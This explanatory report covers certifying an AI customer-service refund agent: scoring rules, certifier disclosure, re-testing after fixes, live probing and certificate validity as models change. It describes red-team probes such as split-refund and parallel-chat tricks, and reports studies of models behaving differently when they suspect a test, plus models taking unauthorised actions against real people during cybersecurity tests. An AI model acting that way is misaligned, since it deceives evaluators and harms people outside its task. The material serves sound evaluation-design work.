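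Douglas (2007), in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, found in simulations that averaging did well under almost all conditions, and that combining closely related tests made decisions more reliable. In the Japanese data, the reliability of the strict rule likewise rose from 0.33 to 0.50 when Onishi merged the two scores from the clinical encounter and required a pass in each of the three remaining parts. The American medical licensing exam had a similar structure at the time. Candidates had to pass clinical skills, communication and spoken English separately, but within clinical skills a good physical examination could make up for weak notes.

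According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (2025), teachers in healthcare often believe strongly that students should pass every paper, even though averages tend to be more reliable. Reliability is a good reason to use averages, but it means only that the exam would reach the same decision again, even if that decision is bad. For example, a weighted score would consistently certify the agent that scored 40 for security.

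### How a strict rule gets softened

If one failure is enough to deny a vendor its certificate, the vendor will look for ways to remove the requirement instead of meeting it. The refund agent's owner could ask for a scope that excludes the refund tool, or argue that the requirement on refunds does not apply because staff "normally" handle difficult cases. Each requirement removed is also one fewer that the agent could fail by chance. If the agent has a 1 per cent risk of failing each control, removing 20 of the 65 raises its chance of passing from 52 to 64 per cent without any change to its behaviour.

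Doctors' certificates can raise the same problem. Margolis and colleagues discuss cancer specialists who mainly treat breast cancer, take an exam focused on it, and receive a certificate in general oncology. A patient with a different cancer has no way of knowing that the exam focused on breast cancer. But it would be odd to examine these doctors mostly on diseases they never treat, and Margolis and colleagues suggest that narrower certificates with narrower names could solve the problem. For the shoe shop, that would mean a certificate for "answering questions about refunds" that doesn't mention paying refunds.

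An all-or-nothing rule can also weaken the standard itself. Failing any mandatory requirement could block a vendor's sales, so vendors on the drafting committee have good reason to resist demanding ones. "No more than $200 refunded without approval" might become "has a policy on refund limits", which any vendor can easily meet. Under a weighted score, the committee could include the harder version and let vendors lose a few points on it. The strict rule may therefore produce a list of easy requirements that everyone passes, and passing it would mean less than a decent average on a hard list. Aviation regulators have some flexibility here, since they can accept a different design that they find equally safe. A standard for agents could allow the same, as long as the certifier published each substitution.

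A strict certificate also doesn't reward anyone for doing better than the minimum. An agent that overpays in 0.9 per cent of conversations gets the same certificate as one that overpays in 0.01 per cent. Once the shop has passed, it has no commercial reason to pay its engineers for further improvements unless its insurer asks for them.

### Why certifiers publish so little

This last drawback comes from how the certifier reports its results, which is a separate choice from how it combines them. A certifier could average the results and publish only "passed", or use an all-or-nothing rule and publish every measurement. Economists have mostly studied how certifiers report results.

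Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may profit most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, explain that all but the worst sellers pass in this model. Suppose the value of refund agents to a buyer is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. If all but the worst agents are certified, a certified agent is worth $50,000 on average, and buyers assume that an uncertified one is worthless. A vendor would therefore pay almost $50,000 for a certificate that gives buyers almost no information. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, though it doesn't have to.

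The result counts against the claim that strict certifiers resist pressure. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes that a certificate like this is safe from bribery because it offers nothing worth a bribe. Once producers can choose how much to invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal something about quality to reward them, and bribery becomes tempting again.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen asked what a certifier should do if it only wanted to inform the public. They found that it should still withhold some information, because certification is voluntary and takes vendors time and money. Suppose that auditing one of the same agents costs its vendor $20,000. If the certifier publishes exact scores, the vendor of an agent worth $40,000 gains nothing by applying. It would have $20,000 left after paying for the audit, and buyers would pay that much for the agent uncertified, because uncertified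 agents range in value from nothing to $40,000 and are worth $20,000 on average. Vendors of agents worth less than $40,000 therefore don't apply, and buyers can't tell those agents apart.

Now suppose the certifier publishes exact scores only above $40,000 and gives agents between $20,000 and $40,000 a "pass". Buyers value an agent with a pass at $30,000 and one without a certificate at $10,000. The difference just covers the cost of the audit, so vendors in the middle range apply. Buyers can't tell those vendors apart, but the average squared error in buyers' estimates is still three-quarters lower than before. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an "honors" scheme, after schools that single out their best students and give everyone else the same diploma.

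In this example, a plain pass-fail certificate would inform buyers better than exact scores only if an audit cost more than about $31,500. It can do better than even the honors scheme when audits are expensive and good products are rare.

Real labels fit the theory fairly well. Only five of the 174 voluntary environmental labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance is efficient enough, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. If a government made certification of agents mandatory, certifiers would no longer need vague grades to attract applicants.

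None of this is an argument for the all-or-nothing rule. Harbaugh and Rasmusen state in a footnote that their model doesn't suit products that fail because of one bad attribute, such as a hazardous chemical, and a refund agent with a security hole is a similar case. They also assume that vendors know their own quality. They mention work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole on vendors that don't, for whom it can matter whether failed attempts become public. The popularity of pass-fail badges doesn't show that buyers are content with them. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate whenever sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher standard could make the market work better.

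### Grading the depth of the check

Tiers can reflect how thorough an audit was rather than how many requirements an agent passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four such tiers, called AI Assurance Levels, for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it.

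| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
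| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. The two later dates depend on large investments that nobody had yet made.

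These audits are far beyond a shoe shop's budget, and the proposal leaves out companies that only use other people's models, but the distinction is still useful for agents. Passing every requirement can mean less if the auditor only read documents. For the refund limit, a light check might cover the shop's written policy and a few test conversations. A deeper one would include the payment tool's code and three months of records from the payment processor. An insurer might reasonably prefer an agent that failed one minor requirement under the deeper check to one that passed all 40 under the light one.

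A scheme should grade the agent's performance separately from the thoroughness of the audit. AATCS combines the two. Its Bronze grade has lower score thresholds than Silver and requires a shorter audit without a full attack exercise, so a buyer who sees "Bronze" can't tell whether the auditor found weaknesses or just tested less thoroughly. "All 40 requirements passed, level 1 check" would be clearer. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model fully credible only if the model has been audited too, so the lack of a model audit also limits the level an agent's audit can reach.

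### A strict certificate with a detailed entry

A certifier that uses an all-or-nothing rule can still publish all 40 results. The entry for a certified agent then lists 40 passes, so publication gives a vendor that only just met the standard no new reason to stay away. Under a weighted rule, the entry would also list the failures hidden by the average, and some of the vendors that Harbaugh and Rasmusen worry about would decide not to apply.

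The registry entry can also restore some reward for exceeding the minimum. With the vendor's consent, the certifier could add the measured result to a requirement, such as "no overpayments in 2,000 conversations", like an honors grade. The entry should always include the number of tests. Margolis and colleagues warn that exam scores for single topics are often unreliable because they rest on few questions, and that candidates may misread them as real strengths or weaknesses. Buyers could likewise misread a perfect record over 12 conversations as a real strength.

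The remaining decision is which requirements should have a veto. The exam research suggests treating closely related measurements as one result, and the arguments about security and harm suggest giving a veto to any requirement that guards against serious harm to someone. If ten of 65 controls had a veto and the agent needed 80 per cent of the other 55, a sound agent with a 1 per cent risk of error on each control would pass about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent if all 65 had a veto. An agent that paid out $340 in two halves would still fail, even if it answered questions about delivery times politely.

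The certifier should publish the list of vetoes and the reason for each before it accepts any applications. A vendor that wanted the refund limit to no longer be a veto would then have to argue for that in public before it knew whether its own agent would pass.

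## What does re-testing a live agent after a fix prove?

If failing the refund limit vetoes certification, the shoe shop can't get its certificate until the certifier closes that finding. On 12 November the shop reported fixing the problem by adding a cap per order to the refund tool and a sentence to the agent's instructions. The certifier has to find out whether the fix works, whether it broke anything else, and whether customers are getting the repaired version. It does this by *re-probing*, or testing the deployed agent again, either after a fix or at intervals.

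### From the failed conversation to the live agent

Before the agent is fixed, the certifier needs a record of the failure detailed enough to reproduce it, including the whole conversation, the agent and model versions, the tool settings and the order details. If the failing order was two days old and the re-test uses one past the returns deadline, the agent will refuse the refund because of the deadline, whether or not the splitting problem is fixed.

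The certifier has seen each failing conversation fail only once, so it should also replay each one on the unrepaired agent to estimate how often it fails. That rate determines how many clean replays are needed after the fix. If a conversation fails half the time, five are enough, because an unchanged agent would pass all five only 3 per cent of the time. If it fails in 5 per cent of runs, 59 are needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The shop therefore has to keep a copy of the old version, disconnected from real payments.

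The shop's engineers then make the fix, give the agent a new version number and tell the certifier what they changed. They changed two things, and a test that only counts overpayments can't show which one stopped them. The certifier can find out from the refund tool's log of blocked payments. If the agent still tries to pay the second $170 in 5 per cent of runs and the tool blocks it every time, the agent meets the requirement. But all the protection then comes from the tool, and the overpayments would return if someone later loosened its checks, so the registry entry should name the tool as the control.

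Replaying the failing conversations on the new version rules out a fix that did nothing, such as a setting that an engineer saved but never switched on, but not a fix that only blocks the known prompt. If the engineers had added a filter for messages containing "two halves", every replay would pass, and a customer who asked for "the left shoe today and the right one tomorrow" would still get $340.

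To catch a filter like that, the certifier tries variants that the shop hasn't seen. These should reach the same fault by different routes, since rewordings of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. The customer might ask for three payments instead of two, claim a goodwill payment on top of a refund, or open two chat windows at once. If the fix left one route in five open, a test of 14 routes picked at random would miss the fault only 4 per cent of the time. Nobody can list every route, so this calculation is a guide to how many to test, not a guarantee that the fix works. The two chat windows could well defeat the shop's new tool, because if both ask for $170 at the same moment, each check may find no earlier refund on the order and let the payment through.

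Next the certifier re-runs tests that the agent passed before, to check whether the fix broke something. If the new sentence in the instructions makes the agent turn away one in ten customers who are entitled to two small refunds, a test of 20 such conversations would miss the problem 12 per cent of the time. Re-running every test also gives a sound agent more chances to fail. The agent has passed 33 requirements so far. If each of those tests has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound agent, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one of them fails although nothing is broken. The certifier should decide beforehand that an unexpected failure leads to a longer test of that requirement, not an automatic refusal.

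How much to re-run depends on the change. The new tool can affect only conversations that involve refunds, while a new sentence in the instructions could affect any conversation. Under AI Assurance Lab's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, changes to prompts or safety controls can trigger a reassessment. The lab, at the University of Massachusetts' medical school, tests AI systems for medical learners on 25 scenarios. After a fix, it decides whether the applicant needs a limited or full reassessment, and it confirms the scope and fee in writing before starting. The tester should make this choice, because an applicant would nearly always prefer the cheaper option. The prospect of a smaller re-test also gives the shoe shop a reason to put the whole fix in the refund tool and leave the instructions alone, which is probably the better repair.

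All of this can happen on a test copy. The last tests have to involve the deployed system, because the fix may be present in the copy but not in production. The shop might not have released the new version yet, or only to some of its servers. Conversations are a poor way to discover this. Suppose 10 per cent of customers still reach the old version, on which the trick works in 5 per cent of runs. The trick then works 0.5 per cent of the time across all customers, and the certifier would need 598 clean conversations to rule that out. A better check is to compare the version identifiers on every server with those of the tested copy, and to send two $170 refund requests on a test order straight to the tool on each server, since an old tool would pay both.

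### Three chances at a 20-run test

Suppose one of the failing conversations makes the unrepaired agent fail in 5 per cent of runs, and the fix did nothing. The agent will still pass all 20 replays with probability 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. The certifier needs 59 replays to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

If the shop may try again after a failure, an unrepaired agent is much more likely to pass. It fails a 20-replay test 64 per cent of the time, so it fails three in a row about 26 per cent of the time (0.64^3). Given three attempts, it therefore passes at least once about 74 per cent of the time.

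| Clean replays required | Unrepaired agent passes in one attempt | In up to three attempts | In up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 per cent | 74 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 80 | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |

A retry can be hard to recognise. A tester who keeps going until the agent produces 20 clean runs in a row is giving it unlimited attempts, and the unrepaired agent needs only 36 conversations on average to pass. The certifier should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and count every one.

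It also has to log every attempt, including abandoned ones. "Passed 20 replays" means much less if it was the third try, and a reader can't know that unless the log includes the other two. Private rehearsals are harder to control. The shop could run the test every night for a week and send in the one clean transcript. The certifier should refuse such a transcript unless it comes with the records of every run.

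For the refund limit, one overpayment shows that the fix doesn't work, so the shop should get another attempt only after changing the agent again. When a requirement tolerates a small failure rate, a good agent can still fail the test by chance. One that fails 0.5 per cent of the time will fail a 59-run test about once in four attempts. The certifier can allow for this by permitting several attempts and requiring more runs in each. With 80 runs per attempt, an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing at least one of three attempts. These figures hold only if the certifier sets the number of runs and the maximum number of attempts before testing begins.

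The certifier can also run out of variants. To repair the agent, the shop has to see the conversations that went wrong, and its engineers can then block those conversations without fixing anything else. The certifier should therefore keep its variants secret until the test and replace the whole set after a failed attempt. At 14 variants per attempt, three attempts would take 42 different ways to ask for the same refund. A certifier that can't think of that many has a practical reason to allow fewer attempts.

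### Probing an agent that is serving customers

Probing the live refund agent has real consequences. If the probe succeeds, $340 leaves the shop's account, the customer's card statement changes, and somebody has to reverse both. If the agent behaves properly, it may hand the conversation to a member of staff. At five minutes each, 200 handovers would take almost 17 hours of staff time, which would probably cost more than the computing. The risks grow with the agent's tools and skills. AISI (2026) reported that in cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the tests, though without causing real-world harm. Before probing a live agent, the certifier and the shop should agree on a spending cap, how to undo each action, and who can stop the test.

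Test accounts limit the damage, but an agent may treat them differently from real customers. Their payments might go to a dummy processor, or the shop might release new versions to test accounts first, so the certifier would see a fix that customers didn't have yet. To avoid this, the certifier could act as a mystery shopper, buying a few pairs of boots under ordinary names, trying to get too much money back, and settling up with the shop afterwards. This is too slow and expensive for hundreds of runs, so it makes sense to do most of the testing on the copy and make perhaps a dozen purchases on the live system.

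Testing without the vendor's permission raises further problems. AgentClear's *Background checks for AI Agents* advertises tests of live agents with "No vendor permission needed". A buyer submits the agent's web address, and AgentClear attacks the running agent from consumer devices on home networks, usually finishing within a day. This is attractive because the vendor can't prepare. But the attacks include attempts to extract data, and one that works on the shoe shop's agent could expose a real customer's address to a tester with no right to see it. In some countries the tester might also be breaking the law. An outsider also can't see the refund tool's log or the version numbers, so they couldn't tell a repaired agent from an unrepaired one that happened to pass.

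A certifier can test the shop's live agent without warning and still have permission. The shop could agree in its contract to live tests at any time during the quarter, from accounts it doesn't know, with one named employee able to confirm that a suspicious customer is really the certifier. The shop should also check that its payment processor and model provider allow such tests.

### When the agent suspects a test

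Re-testing assumes that the agent treats the certifier as it would a customer. But Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often recognise that they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, it could pass the re-test even though the fault remains.

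Some evidence points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, during long tasks where the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An agent that mistook a refund test for a test of helpfulness might therefore give refunds more readily than it would to a real customer, and the certifier would record a false failure.

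One newer model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. In an experiment described in a forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in a single environment, and calls it very tentative.

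Even so, a gap of that size would make a short re-test unreliable. If the refund agent broke its limit in 34 per cent of ordinary conversations but only 7 per cent of obvious tests, it would have a 23 per cent chance of passing 20 obvious tests in a row. If it couldn't tell the tests from ordinary conversations, that chance would fall to about one in 4,000.

The certifier can't just adjust its results, because it doesn't know which way a particular agent's behaviour shifts when it detects a test. It can make the probes look ordinary by adding typing errors, plausible order histories and small talk. It can also run the same probes openly labelled as a test and compare the results. A large difference would suggest that neither figure is reliable. These methods don't solve the problem in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026)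 lists evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested among the problems researchers should work on next.

For some requirements, the certifier can avoid this problem. The refund tool blocks a second $170 refund whether or not the model suspects a test, and the payment processor's records show what the agent did when nobody was testing it. It is useful to check the probe results against a month of those records after the fix, and this matters most for requirements that no tool can enforce.

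### Scan, repair and scan again

The payment-card industry has the closest working precedent for re-testing live systems. Its standards body, the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), publishes PCI DSS, a security standard for businesses that handle card data. Many of these businesses must have an outside firm scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. PCI SSC's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) explains the procedure. The firm must be on the council's list of approved scanning vendors and use scanning tools the council has approved. A business passes if the scan finds no weakness rated medium or high. If it fails, it repairs the weaknesses and the firm scans again, until the business passes.

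An established business normally needs a passing scan in each of the last four quarters, but new weaknesses come to light so often that this isn't always possible. A rescan may confirm that the business fixed everything on the first list but find three new problems. Under PCI SSC's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, the business can then use several scans that together show it found and fixed the weaknesses that quarter. This doesn't apply to businesses that missed a scan, ran an incomplete one or left old weaknesses open from one quarter to the next. A certifier of agents could make the same distinction. If the re-test of split refunds exposed a leaked address, the certifier could close the old finding and open a new one instead of treating the repair as a failure.

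The industry's assessors also examine the report of every scan and rescan from the past 12 months, according to the copy of the standard's text on WithPCI, a third-party site.

Repeating a card-industry scan until it passes does little harm because luck plays a small part in the result. A scanner that finds an outdated program will normally keep finding it until somebody updates the program. But an agent that pays out on one run in 20 can pass a re-test without any change. A certifier that copied the card industry's rule without specifying the number of runs and attempts would eventually pass every agent whose owner kept paying for re-tests.

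Scans are also less disruptive than probes. PCI SSC compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test, in which a person tries to break in, to picking the lock. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010), which set out the scheme's early rules, required scanning firms to make reasonable efforts not to disrupt or alter the customer's systems. A refund probe on the live system can't avoid disruption in the same way, because an agent that fails the test makes an actual payment.

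The 2010 rules also made customers stop their own defences from interfering with the scan. Defences can interfere with tests of agents too. If the shop's fraud filter locked the certifier's account after the third of 80 conversations, the other 77 would never happen, and the certifier should not count them as clean. Exempting the account from the filter would prevent this, but would make the account easier for the shop, and perhaps the agent, to recognise. Spreading the probes over many ordinary accounts is more work, but it avoids both problems.

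Three months between checks gives attackers plenty of time to exploit new weaknesses. According to Qualys, a security company cited by PCI SSC, attackers in 2023 exploited a quarter of high-risk weaknesses on the day they were disclosed and another half within 19 days. PCI SSC requires scans at least quarterly but recommends more frequent ones. AIUC-1 sets the same quarterly minimum for its technical tests, though a trick for getting refunds from an agent could spread among customers as quickly as attackers exploited those weaknesses.

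### Who should run the re-test?

A business that needs a card-industry scan chooses its own scanning firm from the approved list, and the firm's report includes advice on repairs. The shoe shop also pays for its own re-test. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the party being audited chooses and pays the auditor. They give their highest grade for independence to auditors whom somebody else appoints and pays. The best evidence on whether this independence matters comes from audits of factory pollution.

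Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

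The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them under a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

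Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, but 59 per cent were above it in the repeat measurements. Almost three-quarters of the reported figures for particles were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. A result just inside the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very good one.

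The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, which suggests that the old system's incentives were more to blame than a few dishonest firms. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

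The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because every plant under that system got all of its parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so these probably helped, but the researchers didn't randomly assign them to only some plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements do little if a plant can still look for a lenient auditor, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee is too low to pay for the work. A certification scheme that adopted only the repeat measurements therefore couldn't expect an 80 per cent improvement. It is also unclear how far results from mostly textile plants in one Indian state apply to software.

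The full package would be feasible for AI agents. Vendors could pay their fees into a common fund, which would assign testers at random and pay a second tester to repeat one re-test in five. A tester who approved ten useless repairs in a year would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked. A single disagreement between testers wouldn't prove much, because an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time passes a 59-run test 55 per cent of the time, and two honest testers would disagree about it about half the time. The fund would have to compare testers over many agents, much as the Gujarat researchers averaged the errors in many readings before they set an auditor's fee.

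The surprise visits are also worth copying in re-tests. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters just for the day. A shop that knew the date of its re-test could likewise give its agent stricter instructions that morning and remove them in the evening.

### Closing the finding

Once the deployed agent has passed, the certifier updates the registry. Suppose using two chat windows did get past the refund limit in version 3.3, and the shop's engineers fixed this in version 3.4, which handles one payment per order at a time. The log for the refund limit might look like this, with invented dates:

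| Date | Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 3.2 | 200 conversations about large refunds | Failed: over the limit in 5 |
| 24 November | 3.3, test copy | 80 replays of each failing conversation, 14 new routes | Failed: over the limit on 1 new route |
| 3 December | 3.4, test copy | The same replays plus the newly failed conversation, 14 fresh routes, and the 33 requirements passed earlier | Passed |
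| 4 December | 3.4, live | Version check and direct refund requests on every server, 12 purchases | Passed |

The certifier can now change the refund limit from "failed" to "passed". The top line of the entry becomes "Not certified: 34 passed, 0 failed, 6 not assessed". The agent remains uncertified because re-testing refunds doesn't show whether it meets the six unassessed requirements, such as not revealing one customer's details to another. The figure of 34 also depends on the third row. If the certifier hadn't repeated the 33 earlier tests, or at least established that the repair couldn't affect them, those passes would apply only to version 3.2.

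Vendors will be tempted to claim more for a passed re-test than it proves. A scanning firm's report doesn't show that a business meets any other requirement of the card standard, according to PCI SSC's *I have had an external vulnerability scan completed by an ASV*, and the council doesn't endorse any certificates or letters that the firm adds to the report. AI Assurance Lab tells applicants that its assessments apply only to the version tested and are neither a certification nor an assurance of future performance. The shoe shop's certifier should put a similar statement in the letter that closes the finding, since the shop may well show it to the sportswear chain.

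When the last six results are in, the certifier's reviewers still have to decide on the certificate. They may reasonably ask why the first repair failed and whether the shop tested it before reporting the problem as fixed. If the live agent starts splitting refunds again in March, the reviewers will also see from the log that it has failed this way before, which is a good reason for the certifier to be less patient the second time.

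## How long does a certificate hold when the agent keeps changing?

Suppose the refund agent passes its last six requirements and the certifier issues a certificate on 15 January 2027, valid for 12 months. It covers version 3.4 of the agent, running on the September 2026 version of the rented model, with three tools. On 20 April the AI company changes the model without changing the product name or telling its customers. On 7 June the shop adds a tool that pays refunds by bank transfer to customers whose cards have expired. The certificate is valid for another seven months, but much of the evidence behind it no longer applies to the agent in use.

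### Changes that put old results in doubt

An agent can get worse even if its owner never touches it. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, attribute this to updated models, stale search indexes, altered tools and expired permissions. They describe an agent that staff in an aerospace company's legal department had built to handle sensitive work. No one could answer when asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly.

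The table applies the main kinds of change to the shoe shop.

| Change | Who can see it | Earlier results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The AI company; the shop only if the company announces it or somebody detects it | Every result based on test conversations |
| Instructions (the prompt) | The shop | The same results, though a small edit may affect few of them |
| Tool added or altered | The shop, or an outside supplier that runs the tool | Limits that another tool enforces, and tests of how the agent uses its tools |
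| Permission | The shop's administrators | Results about what the agent can't reach, such as other customers' details |
| Data source | Whoever maintains it, perhaps the marketing team | The accuracy of answers, for example about returns |
| Use | The shop if it planned the change; perhaps nobody if customers' habits shift | Every measured failure rate, because real conversations no longer resemble the tested ones |

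The certifier doesn't appear in the middle column. It learns of a change only if somebody reports it or a test picks it up.

An agent can gain new powers through its tools without any change to its own code, which makes these changes easy to overlook. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gets access to email, files or payments. A supplier can have a similar effect by rewriting a tool's description, because the model relies on it to decide when to use the tool. The paper recommends a new approval in both cases.

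Paying for a fixed, named version of a model doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change their software or hardware, or alter the model to block a new attack, and third parties rarely check. Sometimes even the provider doesn't notice a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded its models' answers in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

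### A new model and a second way to pay

Suppose 18 of the refund agent's 40 results came from test conversations, 12 from the code or settings of its tools, and 10 from documents and records. The April update puts the 18 in doubt, because the new model might invent a returns policy or refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them. It can't exceed the refund limit, because the refund tool still blocks any payment that would take an order's refunds past $200. The certifier could therefore repeat the conversation tests and keep the other 22 results.

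The June change does nearly the opposite. The agent probably answers questions about returns as well as it did the day before. But the refund cap on each order is part of the old refund tool and doesn't count bank transfers, so a customer could get $170 back on a card and another $170 in a bank account. The new tool also breaks the requirement that refunds go only to the card that paid, because the shop built it to send refunds to bank accounts. The certifier had checked the shop's refund log against the card processor's records, which don't include bank transfers.

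All three results rested on tool settings or outside records, which are normally stronger evidence than conversations. A certifier that repeated only the conversation tests after each change could easily miss all three problems.

### Expiry dates, interval tests, listed changes and logs

A scheme can respond to change in several ways, and they differ in how soon somebody looks at the new agent.

| Rule | April's model update | June's payment tool |
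|---|---|---|
| Certificate expires after 12 months | After 270 days | After 222 days |
| Tests every three months | After 86 days, if the tests cover whatever got worse | After 38 days, if a tester asks for a bank transfer |
| Re-certification on listed changes | Never, unless somebody detects the update | Before launch, if the shop reports it |
| Continuous evidence from logs | Once enough conversations have gone wrong | After the first double payment, if the logs cover both tools |

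An expiry date is easy to administer and works even if nobody notices that the agent has changed. It also helps when the agent stays the same but the evidence goes out of date, as happens when fraudsters learn new tricks. But 12 months is too long for an agent that changes every week, and may be needlessly short for one that never changes. AIUC-1 reduces the problem by adding quarterly tests.

Re-certification on listed changes is the only one of these rules that can stop a bad change before it reaches customers. But a long list could void the certificate over a spelling correction in the agent's greeting, while a list of only "major" changes leaves the shop to decide what is major. A better list would set a response for each kind of change: a note to the certifier for the greeting, repeated conversation tests for a new model, and approval before launch for any tool that moves money.

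Logs cover every day of the year, but they record only the requests customers have already made. If nobody has yet asked for the same refund by both card and bank transfer, a record of 5,000 correct refunds doesn't show how the agent would handle that request. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform for turning operating logs into compliance evidence, presents the logs as a basis for compliance work, not a replacement for it.

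Frequent automatic checks also raise false alarms. If a daily check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97 per cent. Levy and Berger accept that more checks mean more cost and noise, and would keep the strict checks for agents in areas such as finance, law and customer service.

These rules work best together. Zhang and Xu propose combining periodic reviews with action whenever an event calls for it. For the refund agent, a list suits changes the shop makes, since the shop always knows about those. Changes by the AI company require quarterly tests and some way to detect a new model. The expiry date covers any changes the other rules miss.

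### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

European law has its own test for when a change requires a new assessment, though only for high-risk systems, and the refund agent probably isn't one. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

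Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Makers of medical devices in the United States can similarly get planned changes approved beforehand.

If the Act applied to the refund agent, the shop could have written into its first assessment that it would adopt a new model whenever that model passed the 18 conversation tests. It could then reasonably argue that a switch under that procedure was planned. It couldn't reasonably argue this for the April update, which it didn't know about. Even so, the update would be a substantial modification only if it affected compliance, and the shop would have to repeat at least some of the tests to find out. The bank-transfer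 tool is more clearly a substantial modification, because it was unplanned and defeats the refund limit.

It is less clear how specific a plan must be. If "we will update the model from time to time" were enough, providers could exempt almost any change. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still being drafted in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

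A certification scheme doesn't have to wait for the guidelines. The certificate could list the changes the shop may make, the test each one must pass, and how much the results may change before the certifier has to review the agent again.

### Telling from its answers whether a model has changed

The shop's software sends text to its rented model and gets text back through an online address called an endpoint. The shop can't inspect the model itself, and it can't learn much by asking the same question twice, because the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

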